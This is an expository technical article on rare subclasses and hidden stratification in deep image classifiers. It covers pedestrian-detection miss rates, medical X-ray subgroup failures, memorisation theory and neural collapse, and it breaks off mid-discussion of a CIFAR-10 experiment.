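# Rare subclasses in deep classifiers and the safety of perception systems

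## Classes, subclasses and what an average score conceals

A rare subclass is a recognisable group of examples within one of a classifier's categories. It makes up only a small part of that category's training data and has no label of its own. For example, people in reflective workwear could be a rare subclass of "pedestrian". A classifier may do well on the category as a whole but badly on the subclass, and the usual test scores give little sign of this. In a car's perception system, the software that turns camera images into a list of what is on the road, such a weakness can affect whether the car brakes for someone.

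### What a classifier learns from labels

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. To train it, developers label many pictures by class and adjust the classifier's parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. If every person in the pictures is labeled "pedestrian", training does not require the classifier to distinguish a road worker from an office worker.

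Most current image classifiers are deep neural networks, in which each layer transforms the numbers that the previous layer produced. The penultimate layer outputs a list of numbers for each image, called its features. The final layer combines these into a probability for every class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) writes the classifier as h(g(x)), where g turns an image x into features and h turns features into a confidence. Two images with the same features therefore get the same prediction, however different they look to a person.

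Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, searches for the parameters that make the average error over all training examples as small as possible. With n images x₁ to xₙ and their labels y₁ to yₙ, the quantity to minimise is

R(f) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Here f is the classifier and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Every image has the same weight, 1/n. Pukowski and Osmani (2025) note in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* that this equal weighting lets large classes dominate training at the expense of small ones. The same applies within a class, where a group that makes up 2% of the pedestrians supplies 2% of the pedestrian terms in the sum.

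### Detectors and the miss rate

A pedestrian detector has more to do than a classifier. A street scene may hold a dozen people or nobody, so the detector must also work out where they are. It returns a set of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the testers compare these with reference rectangles that mark the real pedestrians. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, set out the usual rule. A real pedestrian counts as detected if some predicted rectangle overlaps the reference one well enough, meaning that the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together, exceeds 0.5. A pedestrian without such a match is a false negative, and the share of these is the miss rate:

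miss rate = missed pedestrians / (missed pedestrians + detected pedestrians)

A predicted rectangle that matches no pedestrian is a false positive. Testers discard rectangles whose confidence falls below a threshold, and raising that threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities. One detector, ALFNet, missed 7.17% of them with no threshold and 43.94% with a threshold of 0.5. Another, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.20% and 8.14% respectively. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. Benchmarks usually address this by taking the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-positive rates, from one per hundred images to one per image.

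The average score also depends on which pedestrians are included in the test. On CityPersons, a common benchmark of street scenes, most developers report results for a subset named "reasonable", which includes only people at least 50 pixels tall with at least 65% of the body visible. Feifel and colleagues show a scene in which this rule excludes a person standing directly in front of the car, so missing that person would not change the score.

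False positives are of little use for comparing groups of pedestrians, so the comparison has to rest on missed pedestrians. As Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out, a false positive does not correspond to a real person, so it cannot be assigned to a group.

### Groups without labels

A class groups together things that differ. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) gives every example two labels, a class, which the developers have, and a subclass, which they don't. The subclass determines the class, so any example in the subclass "pedestrian in reflective workwear" is also in the class "pedestrian". The term "rare subclass" comes from *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi, 2019), which defines it as an underrepresented region of a class that the data otherwise represent well. One of the paper's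 examples comes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The training set has 5,842 images that share the label "4", and 377 of them, about 6%, show a 4 with a closed, triangular top.

A classifier can perform unequally on such groups while its average score conceals the difference, because the larger groups dominate any aggregate measure. This is called hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the phrase for unrecognised subsets in medical data, and later authors, including Sohoni and colleagues, apply it to the uneven performance itself.

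How rare a subclass is in the training data doesn't determine whether the trained model fails on it. In *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) warn against distrusting every small group, because some are very easy to classify.

### Ten thousand pedestrians

Suppose a class has C subclasses. Write p(c) for the share of test examples in subclass c, and A(c) for the share of those that the model gets right. Then

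average accuracy = p(1)·A(1) + p(2)·A(2) + … + p(C)·A(C)

worst-subclass accuracy = the smallest of A(1), A(2), …, A(C)

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 pedestrians, 200 wear reflective workwear. The detector finds 50% of these 200 and 98% of everyone else.

| Group | Pedestrians | Detected | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective workwear | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 9,604 | 196 | 2% |
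| All | 10,000 | 9,704 | 296 | 2.96% |

The average accuracy is 97.04%, less than one point below 98%, but the worst-subclass accuracy is 50%. A group that makes up 2% of the people accounts for about a third of the misses. A reader who sees only the bottom row can't know this, because a detector that missed 2.96% of every group would produce the same row.

If the detector found none of the 200, it would still score 96.04%. This makes the average a poor guide for choosing between models. A second detector that finds 99.5% of the majority and nobody in reflective workwear would detect 9,751 people, 47 more than the first. It would score 97.51%, so a team that selects on average accuracy would pick it.

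The average also holds only for the mix of people in the test set. If the first detector is used at roadworks where a fifth of the pedestrians wear reflective clothing, its average accuracy drops to 88.4% (0.2 × 50% plus 0.8 × 98%), even though the detector hasn't changed. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a survey of how deployment data come to differ from training data, treat hidden stratification as a subgroup shift of this kind. They distinguish it from deliberate attacks on a model and from kinds of data that were absent from its training.

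One remedy is to give small groups more weight when measuring accuracy. Maxson and colleagues illustrate this with a class in which 90% of the examples have an accuracy of 0.95 and the remaining 10% have an accuracy of 0.10. The ordinary average for the class is 0.865. Weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 0.525, which would make most developers investigate further. But this requires knowing, or at least estimating, which group each test example belongs to.

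Gaps of this size occur in recent models. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis systems, found that a ResNet-50 network was 92.34% accurate overall on one collection of faces but 65.91% accurate on the worst subgroup. On another collection, the same type of network was 98.94% accurate overall and 91.43% accurate on the worst subgroup. These figures probably overstate the true gap a little, because the lowest score among many small groups will be somewhat low by chance alone.

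### Three neighbouring problems

In class imbalance, the most familiar of these, a whole labelled class is small, say 300 cyclists against 10,000 pedestrians, and counting the labels reveals it. Counting labels does not reveal a rare subclass, because the class it belongs to can have plenty of examples overall. Adding cyclists until the two classes are equal does not add to the 200 people in reflective workwear. Pukowski and Osmani credit Robert Holte and colleagues with first observing imbalance within classes. They also report a later argument by Taeho Jo and Nathalie Japkowicz that imbalance between classes does harm mainly by creating small clusters inside them. Pukowski and Osmani consider it an open question how much imbalance within classes matters in general. Their own experiments show that classes of equal size do not guarantee equal results. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with the same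 number of pictures in every class, their networks recognised 95% of the motorcycles and 51% of the boys.

The boundary between rare subclasses and out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything the training data represent, is less clear, partly because papers define "out-of-distribution" differently. *COOkeD* (2025) reserves the term for classes that were absent from training. A known class that looks different counts as in-distribution, so under this definition a rare subclass is always in-distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the term more broadly. They distinguish the conditions a system is designed for from the part of those conditions its model has learned. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the design conditions of a car for the European market. A rare European sign that appears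 in only a few training pictures is inside them but possibly outside what the model has learned, and they count it as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. In 2019, Paterson and colleagues had said only that rare subclasses "may not be out-of-distribution". In practice, the training data can be used to separate the two, since they contain a few examples of a rare subclass and none that resemble an out-of-distribution input, although the distinction is a matter of judgment when there are only three or four examples.

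Lawmakers or auditors name in advance the protected groups, such as those defined by sex, age or race, and a tester with the right records can compute a score for each. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes this use of recorded attributes as current standard practice in medical imaging. A protected group can also be a rare subclass if the training data contain few of its members. Other subclasses depend on details that are unlikely to be recorded, such as whether a pedestrian wore reflective clothing or whether a writer closes the top of a 4.

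Even where the records exist, checking only a short list of groups can miss a failure. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly by sex and by race, and a classifier that gives a positive answer only to black men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each race get a positive answer, so the classifier passes every check on a single attribute even though no black woman ever gets a positive answer.

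### Which groups deserve the name

The failing group may be one that nobody thought of in advance, but defining it by the errors themselves makes worst-subclass accuracy uninformative. If the 296 missed pedestrians from the example counted as a subclass, the detector's accuracy on it would be zero, and every detector that ever makes a mistake would likewise have a worst-subclass accuracy of zero. Kearns and colleagues raise this objection about fairness, noting that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassifies if one defined the group afterwards.

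Plumb and colleagues show how selecting images by their errors can easily mislead. In their example, a classifier gets 90% of pictures of zebras with people right. A search program returns only the other 10%, and its user wrongly concludes that the classifier always fails on such pictures. The pictures fit a sensible description, but the program chose them because the classifier got them wrong. Plumb and colleagues therefore require a group to be coherent, meaning united by a concept that people can understand, and they compare the model's performance on the whole group with its performance elsewhere. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) builds the same safeguard into its definition. Within a class, the error rate must be much higher among images that have some attribute than among images that lack it. Both rates are calculated over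 all the relevant images, including those the model gets right.

A shared property also makes the finding useful. If the finding is that the detector misses people in reflective workwear, a second test can refute it, and developers know which pictures to collect. A list of 296 errors provides neither a testable claim nor guidance on what to collect. When Paterson and colleagues drew 25 misclassified cats at random from their test images, they found it difficult to name anything that set the cats apart.

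Still, being able to recognise a property is not enough. For example, anyone can check whether a pedestrian is in a picture whose file number ends in 7 without looking at the model's predictions. If you test enough properties like this, some will show poor accuracy by chance. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a limited family of rules can pick out, so that real failures can be distinguished from flukes in a sufficiently large dataset. Sohoni and colleagues require subclasses to be "meaningful", and in their mathematical model the members of each subclass form a cluster in an underlying space of features. An engineer with a folder of street scenes can't tell from either condition which groups to examine, and also needs some judgement, from outside the mathematics, about what matters on a road.

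A network might also make the same error on a set of images that share a property no person can name, perhaps a faint trace left by one type of camera sensor. Under Plumb and colleagues' definition, these images do not form a coherent group until somebody can describe what they share, but the network would still fail to detect the people in them. Requiring a recognisable property limits which failures developers can describe, test and repair, but not which failures can occur.

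Worst-subclass accuracy also depends on how finely the classes are divided. Of the 200 people in reflective workwear, the detector finds 90 of the 150 seen by day and 10 of the 50 seen at night. Treating these as two subclasses instead of one lowers the worst-subclass accuracy from 50% to 20%, with the same detector and the same pictures. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so at least one part does no better than the whole. Further division can therefore lower the worst figure but never raise it, which makes a worst-subclass accuracy hard to interpret without a list of the subclasses used.

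## Why some subclasses fail and others do not

A detector might miss half of the people in reflective workwear for several reasons. The training pictures may include too few of them. Their clothing may make them look like signs or barriers. Labelers may have overlooked many of these people in the pictures. Or the detector may depend on something that usually appears with pedestrians but is missing at roadworks, such as a pavement. Collecting more pictures would help with the first problem but might do little for the others.

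Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name the same four causes for medical images: few examples, subtle distinguishing features, inaccurate labels, and misleading cues. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish only two causes, imbalance and inherent hardness. A subclass is inherently hard if it closely resembles a different class. They measure the hardness of a task by the lowest worst-subclass error that any model could achieve, so retraining cannot reduce the error below that limit. Developers can close a gap caused by imbalance if they know which examples belong to the subclass.

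### Changing one cause at a time

CIFAR-100 groups 100 subclasses into 20 broader classes of five. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the 20 broad labels only, then measured how often it gave the right broad label for each subclass. The worst subclass in a class could score more than 30 points below the class as a whole. Rarity cannot explain these differences, because the subclasses are equally large. Chance does not explain most of them either, because the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average when the researchers shuffled the subclass labels within each class.

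They then altered the training data for two subclasses, dolphins and mountains. In one test they removed three quarters of the subclass's pictures, and in another they gave a quarter of its pictures a random wrong class label.

| Training data | Dolphins | All marine mammals | Mountains | All outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 69% | 90% | 87% |
| Three quarters of the subclass removed | 64% | 65% | 71% | 82% |
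| A quarter of the subclass mislabeled | 73% | 67% | 73% | 82% |

Each test changed only one thing, so the results are good evidence that rarity and wrong labels can each cause a subclass to fail. The accuracy of the whole class never fell by more than five points, while the subclass lost up to 19. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountains did almost as much damage as removing three quarters of them, but mislabeling a quarter of the dolphins did much less damage than removing three quarters. Two subclasses are too few to tell which problem is generally worse.

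### Rarity in X-ray data

In medical data, the causes occur together. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined three collections of X-rays, each with subclass labels from a radiologist. The first contains 643 hip fractures from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. For this collection they report sensitivity, the share of fractures that the classifier detects (one minus the miss rate).

For the other two collections, the reported measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. When the AUC is computed for a subclass, all the images with the condition come from that subclass.

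| Class | Subclass | Share of class | Measure | Subclass result | Class result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Subtrochanteric (below the hip joint) | 5% | Sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Hip fracture | Subtle | 6% | Sensitivity | 0.900 | 0.981 |
| Hip fracture | Cervical (neck of the thigh bone) | 13% | Sensitivity | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| Abnormal limb | Metal hardware | 11% | AUC | 0.98 | 0.91 |
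| Abnormal limb | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUC | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Collapsed lung | No chest drain | 20% | AUC | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 80% | AUC | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The hip data suggest that rarity alone does not determine which subclasses fail. The rarest type of fracture, with 29 cases, scored 0.957, while cervical fractures, with 81 cases, scored 0.911. This comparison is weak, because one more miss among the 29 cases would lower the figure by about three points. Only the cervical and subtle fractures had significantly lower sensitivity than the class as a whole, and even their AUCs did not differ significantly from the overall AUC.

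The limb X-rays are a clearer counterexample. The classifier did better than average on images with metal hardware, such as implants, even though they made up only 11% of the abnormal class. It did much worse on images of joint disease, which made up 43%.

Label quality doesn't explain the success with metal either. A radiologist reviewed the original labels and found that they marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal, 85% of the metalwork and only 60% of the joint disease. The metalwork was rarer and less accurately labeled than the fractures, but the classifier still detected it more reliably. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that this is because metal is denser than anything else in an X-ray and so stands out. Wrong labels and faint visual signs are both plausible causes of the poor result for joint disease, and their effects can't be separated with these data.

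In the chest X-rays, the misleading cue is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. A radiologist who reviewed a classifier's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Patients without a drain have not yet been treated, and for them the condition can be fatal.

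The drain probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Patients without a drain were a minority in the data, and small untreated collapses are faint enough that radiologists often miss them too. So three of the four causes may have contributed.

Results from a later detector suggest the gap is avoidable. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, a study by the detector's developer, reports an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for the more dangerous tension type. No tested subgroup did meaningfully worse than the whole test set. The two detectors were tested on different images, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against the idea that the X-rays lack the necessary information.

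### Why a low average error can cost a rare subclass

Rarity matters in ordinary training because each subclass counts in proportion to its size. Suppose that training can produce one of two rules. Rule A is right on 99% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. Rule B is right on 97.5% of common cases and 95% of rare ones. If p is the share of rare cases, then

average accuracy of A = 99(1 − p) + 20p = 99 − 79p

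average accuracy of B = 97.5(1 − p) + 95p = 97.5 − 2.5p

| Share of rare cases | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| 2% | 97.42% | 97.45% |
| 5% | 95.1% | 97.4% |

The two averages are equal when 1.5 = 76.5p, or when rare cases make up about 1.96% of the total. Below that share, A has the better average even though it fails on four out of five rare cases. Moving from A to B gains 75 points on the rare cases and loses only 1.5 on the common ones, but at a share of 1% there are 99 common cases for every rare one. Raising the share of rare cases above the break-even point would give B the better average, but collecting ten times as many pictures with the same mix would not change which average is better.

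Sohoni and colleagues prove that the damage can be almost total. In their Example 3.1, two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe each image, and each of two classes has a common and a rare subclass. In the positive class, the common subclass clusters around (4, 4) and the rare one around (−4, 2). In the negative class, they cluster around (−4, −4) and (4, −2) respectively. The rare subclass makes up a share α of each class, and the clusters become tighter as α shrinks. The classifier is linear and labels an image positive if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero.

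Weights of −1 and 4 classify both subclasses correctly, giving 12 at both (4, 4) and (−4, 2). Equal weights of 1 give 8 for the common subclass but −2 for the rare one, which is therefore misclassified. When α is small, ordinary training still ends up close to equal weights.

The example limits the overall size of the weights and uses the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the result for a correctly classified image moves further from zero. If both pairs of weights are scaled to length 1, the result for the common subclass is about 5.7 with equal weights and 2.9 with the better pair. Equal weights therefore reduce the loss on common images that either pair would classify correctly, and for a small enough α this reduction outweighs the loss from errors on the rare ones. At this scale, and ignoring the spread within clusters, equal weights have the lower average loss whenever the rare share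 is below about 3%.

As α approaches zero, worst-subclass accuracy under ordinary training also falls to zero, at least as fast as α does. Under group DRO, a training method that minimises the error of the worst-performing group, that accuracy approaches 100%. The proof covers only linear classifiers and data constructed for the purpose, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

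### Memorising rare examples

Deep networks can learn curved boundaries, and they typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, including rare ones, even when they do much worse on new images. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains this by treating each class as a long-tailed mixture of subpopulations, with a few that are common and many so rare that the training set contains one member or none. These subpopulations need not be groups that a person could name. The theory assumes that a learning algorithm may be unable to classify a subpopulation accurately until the training data include at least one member.

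Suppose a training set of n pictures includes only one of someone in a carnival costume, labeled "pedestrian". Learning this label can improve overall accuracy by roughly 1/n if such people make up about one in n of future pictures, but by almost nothing if they are far rarer. One picture isn't enough to tell which is the case. In long-tailed data, the useful one-off examples together make up a substantial share of the data, so an algorithm has to fit all one-off examples to get the best accuracy, including oddities and some wrong labels.

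Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training samples, in which the frequency of each item is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the samples appear only once. An algorithm that does not fit them would have an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable. With ten equally large classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%.

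To say when a network has memorised an example i, Feldman compares training with and without it:

memorisation(i) = P(right on i after training with i) − P(right on i after training without i)

If a network gets a picture right 95% of the time when the picture is in its training set and 10% of the time when it isn't, the score is 0.85, which means the label was hard to predict from the rest of the data.

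Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. They then compared the networks trained with a given picture to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training pictures scored at least 0.3. Removing these pictures lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

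Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorised training picture strongly affected accuracy on one test picture of the same class. On CIFAR-100, such pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test pictures, and 774 of these depended strongly on only one training picture. When they removed the influential training pictures, accuracy on the 888 fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. The theory predicts this result for rare subpopulations. However, some of the effect is an artefact, because the most influential pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those were similar but separately taken pictures.

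The theory also implies that methods that limit memorisation, such as compressing a network or adding privacy protection, will reduce accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that many memorised examples don't help with any test picture, and that their memorisation scores look the same as those of useful examples. Feldman's theory predicts this, but it means that developers cannot tell from a high score which rare pictures are worth keeping.

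*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) disputes that Feldman's scores measure memorisation. It uses a network's ability to predict randomly assigned labels as a separate measure of memorisation, and finds no correlation between the two on CIFAR-100. It concludes that Feldman's scores measure generalisation, meaning success on examples outside the training set. This is a serious objection to the word "memorisation", but a weaker one to the finding that accuracy on some pictures depends on a single training example.

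For rare subclasses, the most important assumption is what Feldman calls coupling. A network's answer on one member of a subpopulation correlates with its answers on the others, so fitting one picture of a person in costume helps with the next. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that the benefit can extend beyond that subpopulation, because a network may combine rare features it memorised separately.

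Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, describe a case in which memorising does not help. A network is trained to distinguish cows from camels, using pictures in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It learns the background first because that is the easier feature, so it still gets the minority of exceptions wrong, such as cows on sand. Real pictures have incidental details that the network can use to fit each exception separately, whereas without them it could reduce the remaining errors only by learning what the animals look like. The training error therefore reaches zero before the network has learned to recognise the animals, and it misclassifies new pictures of cows on sand.

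Bayat and colleagues prove this for linear models and find signs of it in deep networks. On Waterbirds, a benchmark where the background is a misleading cue for the type of bird, ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 72.6% on the worst group. Minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, also had higher memorisation scores. A training method designed to counter the effect raised worst-group accuracy to 88.1% but lowered the average to 90.4%. The same method raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, from 47.2% to 90.5%.

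Bayat and colleagues accept that memorisation sometimes helps, so their result limits Feldman's account without refuting it. A network that fits every rare training example may have learned something about the subclass or only about those images. Training accuracy is the same in both cases, so developers need held-out rare examples to tell them apart.

### When more examples help

A common remedy for rarity is to represent each group equally in the training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) report in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that this doesn't always work in fine-tuning, where developers adapt a network already trained on other data to a new task. In some cases imbalanced data improved a subgroup's results, and in others leaving a subgroup out entirely didn't change its results.

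They explain the effect by how far apart the subgroups are in the original network's features, and tests on four image and language datasets support this. If people in reflective workwear have nearly the same features as other pedestrians, pictures of the others can substitute for pictures of them, but if their features are very different, the network needs examples from that group. This fits Feldman's assumption that a subpopulation needs its own examples only when it is distinct enough from the rest. The number of pictures alone is therefore a poor guide to which subclasses are at risk.

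Groups can also overlap, so a performance gap that seems to come from one attribute may come from another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* addresses this in mammograms by adjusting for several attributes together. Architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with misses, although density affected false alarms. This suggests that misses depend more on what the abnormality looks like than on which patients have it.

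Accuracy can also differ between groups because the condition is more common in some than in others, even if the classifier is equally good on all of them. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examines a classifier for enlarged hearts on groups found by an automatic search. The share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% to 61%, but sensitivity, which does not depend on that share, still ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. The AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. The different shares therefore can't explain the whole gap. The AUC range is weaker evidence than it appears, since only one group's AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining patients.

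The effect of wrong labels also depends on whether the network can distinguish the subgroups, as *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains. If an image reveals which subgroup it belongs to, the network can learn a separate rule for each subgroup, so errors in one subgroup's labels can affect that subgroup alone. Otherwise, the network has to apply the same blend of rules to every subgroup, which spreads the errors across all of them.

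*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tested this on mammograms by adding wrong labels to the images from one scanner manufacturer at a time. The features of the mislabeled group shifted noticeably, while those of the other minority group moved only slightly. The effect on accuracy depended on the group's size, how easily a network could identify it, and whether the validation images used to set the decision threshold had correct labels. A team that cleans its training labels but sets the threshold on mislabeled images can therefore still get worse results for one subgroup.

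## Whether a trained network keeps subclasses apart

Most methods for finding an unlabeled subclass search a network's features and rely on the subclass occupying its own region there. For example, a program can pick out pedestrians in reflective workwear without subclass labels if the network places their features close together, but not if it scatters them among those of other pedestrians.

### What an accuracy gap implies

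Sohoni and colleagues argue that a subclass on which a classifier does unusually badly must be at least partly separate from the rest of its class in feature space, because the prediction depends only on the features. If two subclasses of "pedestrian" had identical feature distributions, the same fraction of each subclass would fall in the region that the final layer assigns to "pedestrian". That fraction is the subclass's accuracy, so the two accuracies would be equal. If the accuracies differ, the feature distributions must differ too, and a larger gap in accuracy requires a larger difference between the distributions.

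Sohoni and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large subclasses, on which a classifier is 90% and 60% accurate. The better-classified subclass makes up 60% of the images the classifier gets right (0.9 out of 1.5), and the other makes up 80% of those it gets wrong (0.4 out of 0.5). If the images were divided at random, each subclass would make up about 50% of both groups. With accuracies of 100% and 0%, the classifier's decision boundary would separate the subclasses perfectly.

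The division is much less clean when one subclass is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 pedestrians, 200 (2%) wear reflective workwear, and the detector misses 100 of them. Those 100 make up 34% of the 296 pedestrians it misses, so about two thirds of the missed pedestrians belong to other groups. The other 100 make up only 1% of the 9,704 pedestrians it finds.

The argument is valid, but it establishes only a weak separation, in which the two subclasses fall on either side of the decision boundary in different proportions. The rare subclass may still not form a compact group, and a clustering program may not find it. Such a program groups images whose features are close together, so it tends to pick up the largest differences within a class, which for pedestrians may be lighting or distance from the camera.

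Clustering can almost entirely miss categories that a trained classifier separates well. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examines how the language model OLMo-2 7B represents several categories of moral concern. Simple classifiers trained on labeled examples told the categories apart almost perfectly from the model's internal activity, but clustering the same activity without labels barely recovered them. Agreement between clusters and categories peaked at 0.032, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

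Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often overlooked small clusters, even well-separated ones. They therefore wrote a procedure that splits each cluster into five pieces and keeps a piece as a new cluster if it is more distinct than the original cluster and not too small.

The argument also applies only when there is an accuracy gap between the subclasses on the images that the program clusters. A network that has fitted nearly all its training images has almost no gap on them, so the argument does not apply to their features, although it still applies to new images on which the gap remains. The argument does not work in reverse, because a network can be equally accurate on two subclasses and still keep them far apart.

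### Neural collapse

Other research suggests that long training removes the differences within a class, an effect that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and that is called neural collapse. As *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) summarises it, the features of each class shrink towards their mean late in training, and the class means become equally distant from each other. The final layer's weights line up with these means, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class whose mean is nearest. If the shrinking were complete, all training images of pedestrians would have the same features, and no method could recover a subclass from them.

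Researchers track the shrinking with a measure called NC1, which Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, write as

NC1 = (1/C) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how the features vary around their class mean, and Σ_B how the class means vary around the overall mean. ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, and multiplying by it is the matrix version of dividing. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, NC1 is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, and then by C.

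A low NC1 does not prove that subclasses have merged. Two classes with means at −1 and +1 have a between-class variance of 1. If each class consists of two equally large subclasses that lie 0.2 apart and have almost no spread of their own, the variance within each class is 0.01 and NC1 is 0.005. This looks like collapse, but the subclasses are still perfectly distinct.

NC1 is also an average, so a rare subclass has little influence on it. If one subclass made up only 2% of each class, it could lie about 0.71 from the rest, more than a third of the distance between the two class means, without changing NC1. A network could therefore appear to have collapsed while a rare subclass remained far from the rest of its class.

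In practice, collapse is often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them is around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but exceeds 1 for a difficult subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured NC1 on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. *Topological Neural Collapse* reports that variation within a class, measured by patterns of connection between neurons, grows late in training even as NC1 falls.

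### Subclasses learned and then lost

The most direct evidence that training can erase subclasses comes from *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which studies supervised contrastive learning. This method pulls together the features of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels, rather than penalising wrong predictions as ordinary training does. Developers then train a classifier on the resulting features.

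Xue and colleagues define class collapse as occurring when no linear classifier using the network's features can predict the subclass of new images better than a coin toss. In their mathematical model, each image is a sum of separate components plus noise. One component represents the class (such as cat or dog), another the subclass (such as fluffy or not), and a third something irrelevant (such as the background). The network is linear, meaning it multiplies the image by a matrix of weights.

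They prove that every solution with the lowest possible loss gives all training images of a class identical features. Some of these solutions still keep the subclasses apart on new images, because the weights can use the noise in each training image to cancel out the difference between the fluffy and non-fluffy subclasses. New images have different noise, so the difference reappears.

But the solution with the smallest weights, the minimum-norm solution, gives no weight to the subclass component. The loss depends only on agreement within classes and difference between them, so putting weight on fluffiness would make the solution larger without lowering the loss. With this solution, the subclasses merge on new images too. This matters because gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, tends to find simple solutions.

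Xue and colleagues also prove that gradient descent learns the subclass component early in training, provided that this component is strong enough relative to the class component. They observed its later loss in simulations and in a ResNet-18, but did not prove that it occurs. They trained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the 20 broad labels, then tested how well a linear classifier could recover the 100 subclasses from its features. Subclass accuracy rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell. Accuracy on the 20 classes did not fall, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed the loss.

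Features from supervised contrastive learning still contained some information about the subclasses, though not much. In a comparison of losses on CIFAR-100, they gave a subclass accuracy of 26.11%. A classifier that guessed among the five subclasses of each class would get 20% if it always identified the class correctly, and less otherwise.

### Ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues got a very different result with ordinary training. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the five merged labels and continued well after it had classified every training image correctly. By then the features had collapsed into five groups, as measured by NC1.

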